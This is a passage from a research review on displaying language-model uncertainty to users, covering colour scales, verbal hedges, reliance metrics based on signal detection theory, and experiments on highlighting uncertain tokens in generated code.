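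Do and colleagues point out that a red-to-green scale is unsuitable for colour-blind readers and suggest other colours or added shading. Do and Geyer interviewed six people, who wanted different colours for doubtful and reliable text, and then chose orange and blue from an accessible palette. In the second experiment by Do and colleagues, most scores lay near the top of the scale, so the researchers gave that range more shades to make differences visible. This can make a small difference in score look large, so the developer should check that the shades correspond to different error rates.

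Designers can also express doubt in the wording of the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also received answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. One group read them without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

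When the search engine's answers had no hedges, people agreed with them 80.9% of the time and answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, neither significantly different from the results without hedges. People who didn't have the search engine were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because half of the engine's answers were wrong.

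Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording of a hedge matters, but the evidence for this is weak. When they compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. People did want to use the system significantly less after first-person hedges (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5) than after impersonal ones (3.36).

Because the hedges were random, they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made them generally more careful, and in an exploratory analysis the gain appeared to come from over-relying less on wrong answers. General caution helps when a system is wrong half the time, but when a system is right 95% of the time, it could mostly waste effort or lead people to reject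 correct answers.

### Who sets the threshold

The readers Mei and colleagues interviewed wanted to control how much the display showed them. One suggested a personal confidence threshold, and another wanted to start with the parts below 30% or 40%. That control is reasonable because a missed error matters more in a medical leaflet than in a first draft, and the developer doesn't know which the reader is working on.

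Readers can see how many marks a threshold produces but not how many errors it leaves unmarked. The table shows what happens as a reader moves the threshold for the same 1,000 claims with 50 errors, assuming the same bell curves as before.

| Setting | Marks | Errors marked | Share of marks that are errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few marks | 34 | 15 | 44% | 35 |
| Original setting | 125 | 30 | 24% | 20 |
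| Many marks | 327 | 42 | 13% | 8 |

A reader who finds the marks annoying will tend to choose the first setting. It looks better because nearly half of its marks flag real errors, but it misses 35 errors instead of 20. A developer who offers a slider could label each position with the share of errors it caught in testing. Alternatively, the developer could rank the doubtful passages, so that a reader with time for five checks can take the top five without choosing a threshold.

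### What the reader can do next

Readers respond to different doubts in different ways. In the interviews by Mei and colleagues, people preferred to search the web for names, dates and numbers, and to ask the model a follow-up question about vague explanations or unfamiliar terms. When a whole passage seemed unreliable, they would ask for a new version, try another model or drop the passage. They left some doubts alone because resolving them would take too long.

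U-Lens, the tool that Mei and colleagues built from these interviews, combines marks with a ranked list and suggestions for checking. It picks out words, sentences and longer passages that might need checking. A classifier trained on 7,059 labelled items uses signals from the model's text generation to estimate how likely each item is to be supported by evidence, and the least likely go to the top of the list. A language model separately looks for statements that conflict with each other. When the reader selects an item, a card opens that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source. Readers can set how many items and how much explanation they see.

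The researchers compared U-Lens with a simpler display that used the same classifier to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each of 18 participants prepared one answer with each display for an imaginary teammate and had to make five checks per answer. They took 22.3 minutes on average with U-Lens and 28.8 with the simpler display. With U-Lens, they also used fewer of their five checks on text without errors (0.13 on average, compared with 1.75), reported less mental effort (3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6) and wrote better summaries of what they had checked. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference was not significant.

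U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but the evidence that it helped them reach the right verdict is less clear. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ranking, because U-Lens introduced it together with smaller units, explanations and suggestions. The number of wasted checks was very low partly because the researchers avoided answers that were nearly free of errors, where even the top of the list would contain many false alarms.

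Participants chose the suggested step in 43 of 90 checks. One avoided asking the original model because it might "force an explanation" that it was right. Still, 10 of the 18 participants said the explanations made it easier to decide what to ask or look for. Eight said the cards had too much text.

Offering a link doesn't ensure that people open it. In Do and Geyer's study, the design had no significant effect on whether people opened the article. Kim and colleagues found that people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on the linked sources, depending on the group, but the logs recorded a click in only 31% to 35% of cases. Some may have read only the link titles. Studies of checking should therefore record what people do as well as what they report.

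### Showing the spread of answers

Another possible next step is to look at the model's other answers. Ten short answers fit in a list, but longer ones soon become tedious to compare. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool that merges many answers into one diagram. GROVE turns each answer into a chain of words, then merges words from different answers if they match exactly or are similar enough in meaning and context. It draws each answer as a line through the merged words. Lines run together where the answers agree and split where they differ, and words that occur in more answers are larger. Readers can hide rare words, select a word to focus on the answers that contain it, or open the full texts.

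Merging words can also mislead readers. If one answer is "opened in 1931 by the mayor" and another is "opened in 1937 by the king", the merged diagram seems to include "opened in 1931 by the king", which no answer contained. Reif and colleagues draw each answer as a continuous line so that readers can see which words appeared together. Readers can also adjust how similar two words must be before they merge. This setting needs care with factual answers, because 1931 and 1937 occur in similar contexts, and merging them would hide the disagreement that readers need to see.

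Reif and colleagues compared the diagram with a plain list in three experiments, using descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game. In the first, 47 people judged which of two sets of answers was more varied, and accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the diagram. In the second, 44 people answered detailed questions about 20 outputs, such as which name occurred most often, and accuracy was about 6 points higher with the list. In the third, 40 people compared the outputs of two prompts, and accuracy was 10 points higher with the list. Some participants in the first two experiments didn't finish with both displays, so the accuracy comparisons for those experiments include only 36 and 26 people.

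A diagram of this kind could help a reader notice that the model's answers vary widely, while a list is better for seeing exactly how they differ. Most participants liked the idea of having both. However, none of the tasks involved factual errors.

### One answer in two designs

Suppose a model writes: "The bridge opened in 1931. It spans the river near the old mill. Clara Weiss designed it." The bridge actually opened in 1937, and someone else designed it. The model gave 1931 a probability of 0.55 and "spans" 0.25, because "crosses" would have worked as well, and it gave every other word more than 0.8. When a program asks the same question ten more times, six answers give 1931 and four give 1937, but all ten place the bridge near the old mill and name Clara Weiss as the designer.

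One design colours every word by token probability, in five tiers, and lists alternatives when the user hovers over a word. The other underlines a claim only if fewer than eight of the ten new answers support it, and shows the rival answers next to a search button.

| Sentence | Every word coloured | Only doubtful claims underlined |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 (wrong) | "1931" is yellow, and hovering shows 1937 at 0.45 | Underlined, with the note "4 of 10 answers: 1937" |
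| Spans the river near the mill (right) | "spans" is orange, and hovering shows "crosses" | No mark |
| Clara Weiss designed it (wrong) | All dark green | No mark |

The coloured version puts its strongest warning on a harmless verb. A reader who hovers over the verb will see that the alternative means the same thing, but one who doesn't may spend time checking the only correct sentence. The underlined version gives the reader one claim to check and a conflicting date to look for, but it requires the model to generate ten more answers. It doesn't underline the verb because its signal compares meanings, so this advantage comes from the signal, not the underlining.

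Neither version flags the designer's name, which is wrong. The coloured version shows it in the same dark green as the correct words, and the underlined version leaves it plain. To find the mistake, the reader would have to look her up in a source or ask a different model.

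## Measuring whether users catch more errors

To find out whether a display helps people catch mistakes, researchers have to give them a mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones they reject. Researchers also have to count the right answers that people reject, because people who become more suspicious of every answer also catch more errors.

### Better detection or more suspicion

Suppose users judge 20 wrong and 20 right answers. Without a display of error cues, they reject 10 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones. With it, they reject 14 wrong answers and 8 right ones. They catch four more errors but reject four more correct answers, so 26 of their 40 decisions are correct either way.

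Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that every answer raises some amount of doubt in the user, and that wrong answers raise more on average, although the amounts overlap. The sensitivity index d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion c reflects how much doubt users need before they reject an answer. If the doubt about right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, the formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) also uses, are

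d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of wrong answers that users reject, and F is the share of right answers they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.2 becomes −0.84. If d′ is 0, users reject right and wrong answers at the same rate. Users lean towards accepting answers if c is positive and towards rejecting them if c is negative. The last row of the table adds a display that does improve detection.

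| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 26 of 40 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Display that raises suspicion | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 26 of 40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Display that improves detection | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 30 of 40 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

A study that reported only the errors caught would show the same 40% improvement for both displays.

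### Answering twice

A user who accepts a model's answer may have already thought the same thing, so acceptance doesn't always show reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) makes this objection to studies that only count how often people follow correct advice and ignore incorrect advice. A two-stage design avoids the problem by having participants answer a question alone, see the model's advice and then answer again. Researchers analyse only the questions on which the first answer differed from the advice, because participants had to choose between the two only on those questions.

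Bo and colleagues compute three measures from these cases:

- RLR (relative LLM reliance) is the share of good advice that participants follow.
- RSR (relative self-reliance) is the share of bad advice that they resist.
- The appropriate reliance ratio is RLR / (1 − RSR), the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

A low RLR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. If the ratio is 1, participants follow good and bad advice equally often.

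RLR and RSR adapt two measures by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. The original RSR includes only cases in which the participant's first answer was right. Bo and colleagues also include multiple-choice cases in which the participant and the model chose different wrong options, because switching would not have helped. There may be many such cases on hard questions, so RSR values from two studies may not be comparable if the studies define it differently.

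In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. The rejection rate was high because people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the advice was right. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong was weak, with a d′ of about 0.43. People and the AI disagreed in only about a third of cases, so a two-stage study that measures these rates may have to discard most of its data.

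The ratio can also improve when users become more suspicious without getting better at detecting errors. Suppose participants in the first example had initially disagreed with all 40 answers, so that accepting an answer meant following advice. The display that raised suspicion would lower RLR from 0.80 to 0.60 and raise RSR from 0.50 to 0.70. The ratio would improve from 1.6 to 2.0, although the number of correct decisions stayed the same and d′ fell slightly. A study should therefore report RLR and RSR separately, and preferably d′ as well. Many studies report less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counted 13 studies that measured over-reliance but only 8 that measured under-reliance.

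Users may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.13. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A study in which users only judge whether answers are correct would not show whether spotting errors improves their decisions.

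### What to compare the display with

A convincing study needs other comparison groups besides one without the display. Each of the other versions in the table helps check a different explanation for the results.

| Comparison version | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No display | Whether the display changes anything |
| The same amount of marking, placed at random | Whether it matters where the marks are |
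| A plain warning on every answer | Whether the signal adds anything to a general reminder |
| A perfect signal | How much a more accurate signal could still help |

Marks on a text can affect people's judgments even when the marks are random. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a simple classifier that was right 87% of the time. Some saw its prediction with the ten most influential words highlighted, and others saw it with ten random words highlighted. People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones, and even the random ones raised agreement significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. These highlights were used to explain a prediction, so random marks that signal doubt might lower agreement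 instead. Either way, a study needs a control with random marks to separate the effect of the signal from the effect of marking words at all.

The plain warning is a hard baseline to beat because it takes almost no effort to add. Bo and colleagues added the same reminder to verify the information to every piece of advice, so it gave no clue about which advice was wrong. Yet on one of their two tasks, it was the only intervention that significantly improved the reliance ratio.

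Researchers can test whether a more accurate signal would help users by giving them a nearly perfect one. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct machine translations with no highlights, with two kinds of automatic highlights or with "oracle" highlights. To make the oracle highlights, they had three other professionals edit the same texts and marked whatever at least two of them had changed. Results with the oracle highlights differed only modestly from results with the automatic ones, which suggests that a better signal alone would not have helped much. The oracle highlights only approximate a perfect signal, because editors can agree on a change of style or overlook the same mistake. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, to test how thoroughly the translators worked.

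Sarti and colleagues also had every translator do a set of texts without highlights, because translators' speeds varied widely. With only three translators per version in each language, a few fast ones could otherwise have made one kind of highlight look better than the others.

### When slowing people down is enough

Displaying uncertainty may help users catch errors by interrupting their reading, even if the uncertainty signal itself is uninformative. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, describes a tool that attaches checkpoints to the sentences of a model's answer. The checkpoints prompt readers to verify each sentence but don't rate whether it is correct. In a study where 16 participants each used the different versions of the tool, these uniform checkpoints significantly improved how well participants filtered out distorted claims. They also took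 more time and mental effort than feedback in which a language model judged the claims.

If prompts that give no verdict can help people catch errors, a study that compares uncertainty highlighting only with plain text can't attribute an improvement to the token probabilities, because the highlights may just have made people read more slowly. A comparison with randomly placed highlights controls for this, and researchers can also record how long people take. The KAIST prompts came from a list of common types of hallucination and may have taught readers what to look for, so the result isn't evidence that slower reading alone helps. KAIST's summary omits how many correct claims people rejected, so some of the improvement could also come from general suspicion.

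Researchers can test friction separately in many ways. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) collected 73 designs from 24 papers, including a button that users must hold down longer when their request is short.

### What distorts the results

Researchers often make half the answers wrong, as Bo and colleagues did, to get enough errors to study. This makes displays that increase suspicion look more useful than they would if errors were rarer. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the rejection rates from the first example give 785 correct decisions per 1,000 without the display and 605 with it. The display helps users catch 10 more errors, but they also reject 190 more correct answers. It is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human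 Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how often errors occur and how much harm they do.

The share of errors people catch also depends on how common errors are. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and in one experiment they missed more than half when 10% of the items were targets. Users who catch 70% of errors in a test where half the answers are wrong will therefore probably catch a smaller share in everyday use, where errors are rarer.

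Sensitivity is hard to measure with few questions. If a participant sees five wrong answers and rejects them all, H is 1 and d′ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers. 5 out of 5 then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. This makes d′ finite, but the estimate is still imprecise. Even with 20 wrong and 20 right answers, the 95% confidence interval for a d′ of 0.84 runs from about 0 to 1.7. The fall from 0.84 to 0.78 in the first example would therefore not show that the display made detection worse.

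Bo and colleagues gave each participant only two questions per task, so they had to combine answers across people. This can understate how well people detect errors when some are more suspicious than others. Suppose one person rejects 98% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, and another rejects 50% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Each has a d′ of 2.05, but their combined rates of 74% and 26% give a d′ of only 1.29. A display that made some users more suspicious and left others unchanged could therefore lower the combined d′ without affecting anyone's ability to spot errors.

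Many experiments also give participants no way to check an answer. Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult outside sources. Under this rule, participants who see a word marked as doubtful can think harder or reject the answer, but they cannot look it up, which is what the mark should prompt them to do. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses a more realistic setting in which people can search the web alongside a chatbot.

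In a small pilot reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people trivia answers, each with a relevant or unrelated source they could open. Adding "I'm not sure" to answers lowered acceptance from 63% to 57% with relevant sources and from 60% to 50% with unrelated ones. People who opened the source accepted 58% of answers with a relevant source but only 16% with an unrelated one. These figures are hard to explain, because they imply that people who didn't open the source accepted about 62% of answers with relevant sources and 99% with unrelated ones. An unrelated source also doesn't make an answer wrong, and the researchers had made half of all the answers correct.

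### Alarm fatigue and false reassurance

The median participant in the experiment by Bo and colleagues finished in under ten minutes. That is too short to detect alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings after too many false ones. Bo and colleagues cite Maria Cvach's 2012 review of this well-known problem with medical monitors when they caution that their disclaimer might stop working over time. Uncertainty highlighting carries a similar risk, since most marks are false alarms when errors are rare. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow users for days or weeks, with a realistic share of false marks, and compare how often they check marked text at the beginning and at the end.

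Marks can also change how people treat unmarked text. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies signal detection theory to people who work with an automatic alert. Their best strategy is to be more suspicious when the system gives an alert and less suspicious when it doesn't, so users can reasonably trust unmarked text somewhat more. With the earlier signal, which flags 60% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, a mark multiplies the odds of an error by 6, while the absence of a mark multiplies them by 0.44. Users are falsely reassured when they relax more than this justifies, for instance by treating unmarked text as verified.

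The total number of errors caught can hide this harm. Suppose users would catch 10 of 20 wrong answers without a display that marks 12 of them, including half of the 12 and half of the other 8. With the display, they catch 11 of the marked errors but only 2 of the unmarked ones. The total rises to 13, but users catch two fewer of the unmarked errors. Researchers should therefore compare how many of the same unmarked errors users catch with and without the display, especially stable errors, which the signal will usually leave unmarked.

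Earlier research on automation gives reasons to expect such losses, but also an important exception. Berger and colleagues, citing work from the late 1990s, warn that people may defer to a system, especially if they are short of time and know it usually outperforms them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who used risk scores, some of them wrong, to help decide which cases to pursue. The workers still pursued around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, and they seem to have avoided many errors by using other information. Someone who reads a fluent answer about an unfamiliar subject may have no other information unless they open a source.

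## Results for highlighted code

Researchers proposed highlighting uncertainty in generated code before chatbots were common. In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 software engineers about a prototype that translated a Java function into Python. One version coloured low-probability tokens red, and the next offered alternative translations. Red brackets, quotation marks and comments puzzled several engineers, and one said he would have written a marked line "with 100% confidence". The alternatives helped explain the marks, and two engineers found a logic error while comparing them, although having seen the same code in earlier versions may have helped them find it.

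In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), 43 participants saw a wavy underline beneath lines of code the model was uncertain about. They thought it would direct their attention to weak code, but they also wanted to know why a line was uncertain, see alternatives and run the uncertain part separately. Both studies collected opinions and did not measure whether the marks helped people find errors.

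### Three faulty programs and two kinds of highlight

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran that test with 30 programmers from a large American technology company. Half had more than five years of experience with Python, and 16 had never used an AI tool that completes code. Each programmer repaired three short programs that Codex had written in June 2022, all of them faulty:

- Ugly Number checks whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. The program had the right idea but many syntax errors.
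- Most Common Word finds the most frequent word that isn't on a list of banned words. It needed two small repairs.
- Base 7 converts a number to base 7. Deleting one character was enough to pass the tests.

Each participant repaired one program without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and the type of highlighting for each. Participants had up to ten minutes per task and could run unit tests, which automatically check whether a program gives the right outputs.

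To build the edit model, which produced the highlights on likely edits, the researchers had nine other programmers repair the same completions, with six working on each task. A token counted as edited if a programmer changed, deleted or commented out at least one of its characters. The edit model's probability for a token was the share of the six who had edited it, and the display highlighted tokens that at least four had edited. The researchers then set the token-probability threshold to highlight about the same amount of text. The amounts match only in total, because most of the edit model's highlights were in Ugly Number and only one was in Base 7.

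The table shows the averages from Vasconcelos and colleagues. A token survived if the programmer left it unchanged.

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens that survived | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens that survived | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
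| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished about a minute sooner with the edit model's highlights than with highlights on improbable tokens, a significant difference. They were also 40 seconds faster than without highlights, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). They added significantly fewer characters with the edit model than without highlights. They also rated its highlights significantly more useful than those on improbable tokens, though the rating of 3.92 was only about the middle of the scale. One participant explained that the marks didn't show whether to delete something or add to it.

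Highlighting improbable tokens did not produce a significant improvement over no highlighting on any measure.

The differences in unit tests passed were not significant either (p = 0.145), and they mostly reflect who finished in time. Participants ran out of time on 70% of tasks without highlights, 70% with improbable tokens highlighted and 44% with the edit model's highlights. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished early passed all the tests. The time limit probably also hid part of the difference in speed, because tasks that would have taken 11 or 20 minutes both counted as ten minutes. Programmers with less than a year of Python experience passed fewer tests, 8.3% on average, compared with 51.5% for those with more than five years.

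Programmers would have changed many of the edit model's tokens anyway, since only 53.5% survived without highlights. Highlighting lowered their survival to 35.3%, a drop of about 18 percentage points. For improbable tokens, highlighting lowered survival only from 76.8% to 73.9%, so programmers evidently didn't rewrite code just because it was highlighted.

The edit model's highlights don't seem to have discouraged people from changing unmarked code, although several participants said in interviews that they took unmarked code to be correct. With the highlights, 87.1% of unmarked tokens survived. Without highlights, roughly 87% of the tokens that the edit model would have left unmarked survived. The survival rate for all tokens without highlights was lower, at 79.3%, because it includes the tokens that the edit model would have marked.

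### The extra "0" in Base 7

The Base 7 program shows most clearly why the two kinds of highlight had different effects. In base 7, the number 10 is written "13", for one seven and three ones. Codex's program did the conversion but added an extra "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only this "0", and deleting it made the program pass every unit test. Token probability highlighted correct keywords such as "if" and "return". A programmer who followed those highlights would have checked several correct lines before finding the error.

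However, even with the "0" deleted, the program still failed on a special case that the unit tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who had the edit model's highlight left this error in, as did three of the ten with improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven without highlights. Those with the edit model's highlight submitted their code after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 and 7.53 minutes in the other groups. They may have relied too much on the highlight, deleting the marked character and stopping once the tests passed. The evidence for this is weak because only eight people left the error in.

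Highlighting existing text could not have shown participants what was missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where code may be missing, but a tool would first need a way to detect omissions.

### How far the result reaches

The edit model had a large advantage because it was built from repairs to the same completions that participants later saw, so its highlights were close to an answer key. The experiment therefore shows what a very good signal could do, but a real tool wouldn't have that signal. It could have used token probability, but highlights based on token probability didn't help.

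The experiment also didn't test whether highlights help people notice unexpected errors, or whether false marks lead them to rewrite or reject a correct program. Every completion was faulty, and participants could see from the unit tests when a program still failed, so the highlights could help them locate a fault they already knew about.

The total amount of highlighting was the same for both kinds, so comparing them partly controls for the effect of colouring text. But Base 7 had one edit-model highlight and several on improbable tokens, so some of the difference on that task may come from the smaller number of edit-model highlights. One participant remembered an improbable-token highlight on every two or three lines and reported having "completely ignored it".

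With 30 participants, the study could also have missed a small benefit from highlighting improbable tokens. There is little reason to expect one, because on average programmers were slightly slower and passed fewer tests with these highlights than with none. Much stronger models have since replaced Codex, and they are less likely to make the syntax errors that received most of the edit model's highlights. The size of the time saving may therefore be different with current tools.

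### Can a general edit model be built?

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a general edit model on usage logs. Tools such as GitHub Copilot already collect data on the code they suggest and how programmers change it, so a model could learn which tokens people tend to edit. The researchers caution that programmers often change code for style and don't change errors they fail to notice. If most programmers overlook a certain security flaw, the logs will contain few repairs of it, and a model trained on them will leave it unmarked.

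As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a token-level edit model trained on usage logs, although companies may have built one internally. Published models trained on logs mostly predict whether a programmer will accept a whole suggestion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) is an early example, and *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions from a large technology company. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) predicted acceptance before the model had written anything, from signals such as typing speed. Its filter raised the acceptance rate from 18.4% to 34.2% without using the code as input. None of these predictions identifies which part of a suggestion to check, and a suggestion that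 is likely to be accepted may still be faulty.

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) describes the closest published equivalent to a general edit model, which is trained on automatic repairs. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B write solutions to programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, two stronger models tried to repair it, and the researchers kept the smallest change that passed. If neither model succeeded, they used a reference solution where one existed. They labelled every changed line as faulty and trained probes to predict these labels. The probes use the internal state of a Qwen model as it processes the finished code, so they also work on code from commercial models whose internals are hidden. Because the labels come from tests, they can mark errors that programmers would overlook, if the tests cover them.

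The table shows the AUROCs that Gros and Devanbu report for identifying faulty lines.

| Signal | Code by GPT-4o | Code by Qwen2.5 Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Agreement among several samples | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The model's own rating of the line | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.83 |

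Token probability was again the weakest signal, which fits the result with programmers. The probes scored much higher, but they were trained on problems from the same collections as the test problems. When the researchers trained them on the other collections and tested them on functions from real GitHub projects, their AUROCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.66. On the same functions, token probability scored 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for Qwen, so the probes had no clear advantage. Mixing easy and hard collections may also have raised some of the higher figures in the table.

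Like *R-U-SURE?*, which compares sampled continuations to predict edits, this work evaluates the signal against code. None of its research questions is about whether programmers find more faults when they see the signal.

### What programmers wanted

After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants other designs. Almost all rejected exact probabilities, which they found hard to interpret while programming, and one called them "horrible". Many preferred several shades of highlighting, which would let them start with the most doubtful parts of a long program. Some wanted marks on whole lines or blocks, and several asked for a way to adjust the threshold. Participants disliked highlights that changed while they typed, and they preferred not to see a suggestion if it would need many highlights.

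Participants in the later study also saw little use in alternatives for single tokens, because typing a small correction was quicker than opening a menu. Engineers in the two earlier studies valued alternatives. The size of the alternatives may explain this apparent conflict, since participants in the later study said that alternatives for whole lines or blocks would be more useful.

Their overall rankings of the tools are less informative, because each version came with a different program and people often ranked the program instead of the highlights. One person preferred the version that highlighted improbable tokens "because it gave me Python code that worked". Thirteen people put the edit-model version first, nine the version without highlights, and eight the version that highlighted improbable tokens.

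### Highlights with alternatives and explanations

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tested *HiLDe*, a tool that combines highlights with alternatives and explanations. It adjusts token entropy according to how much each choice matters. For each likely alternative token, the code model writes the rest of the line. A second language model then explains how the alternative would change the program and rates how important the change is. A choice between two variable names gets much less weight than one between two ways of protecting passwords. The tool highlights only a handful of important choices, and the programmer can open each one to read the explanations and select another version.

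Eighteen programmers each completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same code model and offered up to five complete alternatives. The researchers chose tasks on which the model tended to write insecure code, but didn't tell participants to focus on security. The finished code contained an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a significant reduction of 31%. The researchers counted 42 deliberate repairs, about 30 of them made with HiLDe. Participants took 76 seconds to accept a suggestion from HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds for the ordinary assistant.

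This is better evidence that users caught errors than the Codex experiment, because insecure code could still run and pass basic tests. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the alternatives and explanations. Every password solution written with the ordinary assistant used an insecure method, and that assistant's alternatives never included the stronger methods that HiLDe listed. Some of HiLDe's benefit may therefore have come from showing a safer option and explaining why it was safer. Testing a version with the same alternatives and explanations but no highlights would show how much the highlights contributed.

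A listed alternative can also fix only part of a problem. One task required the program to open files only from a permitted folder. Participants using HiLDe often chose an alternative that blocked simple ways out of the folder, but none used the function that would also have blocked links in the folder that led to files outside it. They were about as confident in their solutions with HiLDe (4.4 out of 5) as with the ordinary assistant (4.5).

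### Changes written by agents

Coding agents can write changes spanning many files. They often submit these as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before adding them. A reviewer may then face hundreds of lines they didn't write or watch being written.

Reviewers don't always examine these changes closely. Duma and colleagues report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people often direct the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra discussion could mean that reviewers found more errors, that the code was harder to understand, or that the replies were less helpful.

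*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that studies of such reviews offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess a change. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that measures whether uncertainty cues help reviewers catch more errors in agent-written changes. *TokenScope* (2026) presents a tool that links token uncertainty to structural units of a program, which could make the marks easier to use in long code.

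A related experiment suggests that reviewers need help. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge generated assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. If each judgement was a choice between correct and incorrect, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.6. The experiment tested written explanations, not uncertainty cues. Kaufman and Murali conclude that AI assistance may not make code review more reliable.

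Highlighting would also be harder to use on a large change. Suppose an agent changes 500 lines, five of them faulty, and a tool marks 10% of the correct lines. Under the bell-curve assumption from the earlier examples, a signal with an AUROC of 0.78 would mark about two of the faulty lines and about 50 correct ones. A signal with an AUROC of 0.66, the probes' best result on unfamiliar project code, would mark about one faulty line and as many correct ones.

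Like other models that reason first, an agent can write code with high token probabilities even if the plan behind it was wrong. If the agent fails to make a needed change in a second file, a tool has no new line there to highlight.

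## Results for highlighted text answers

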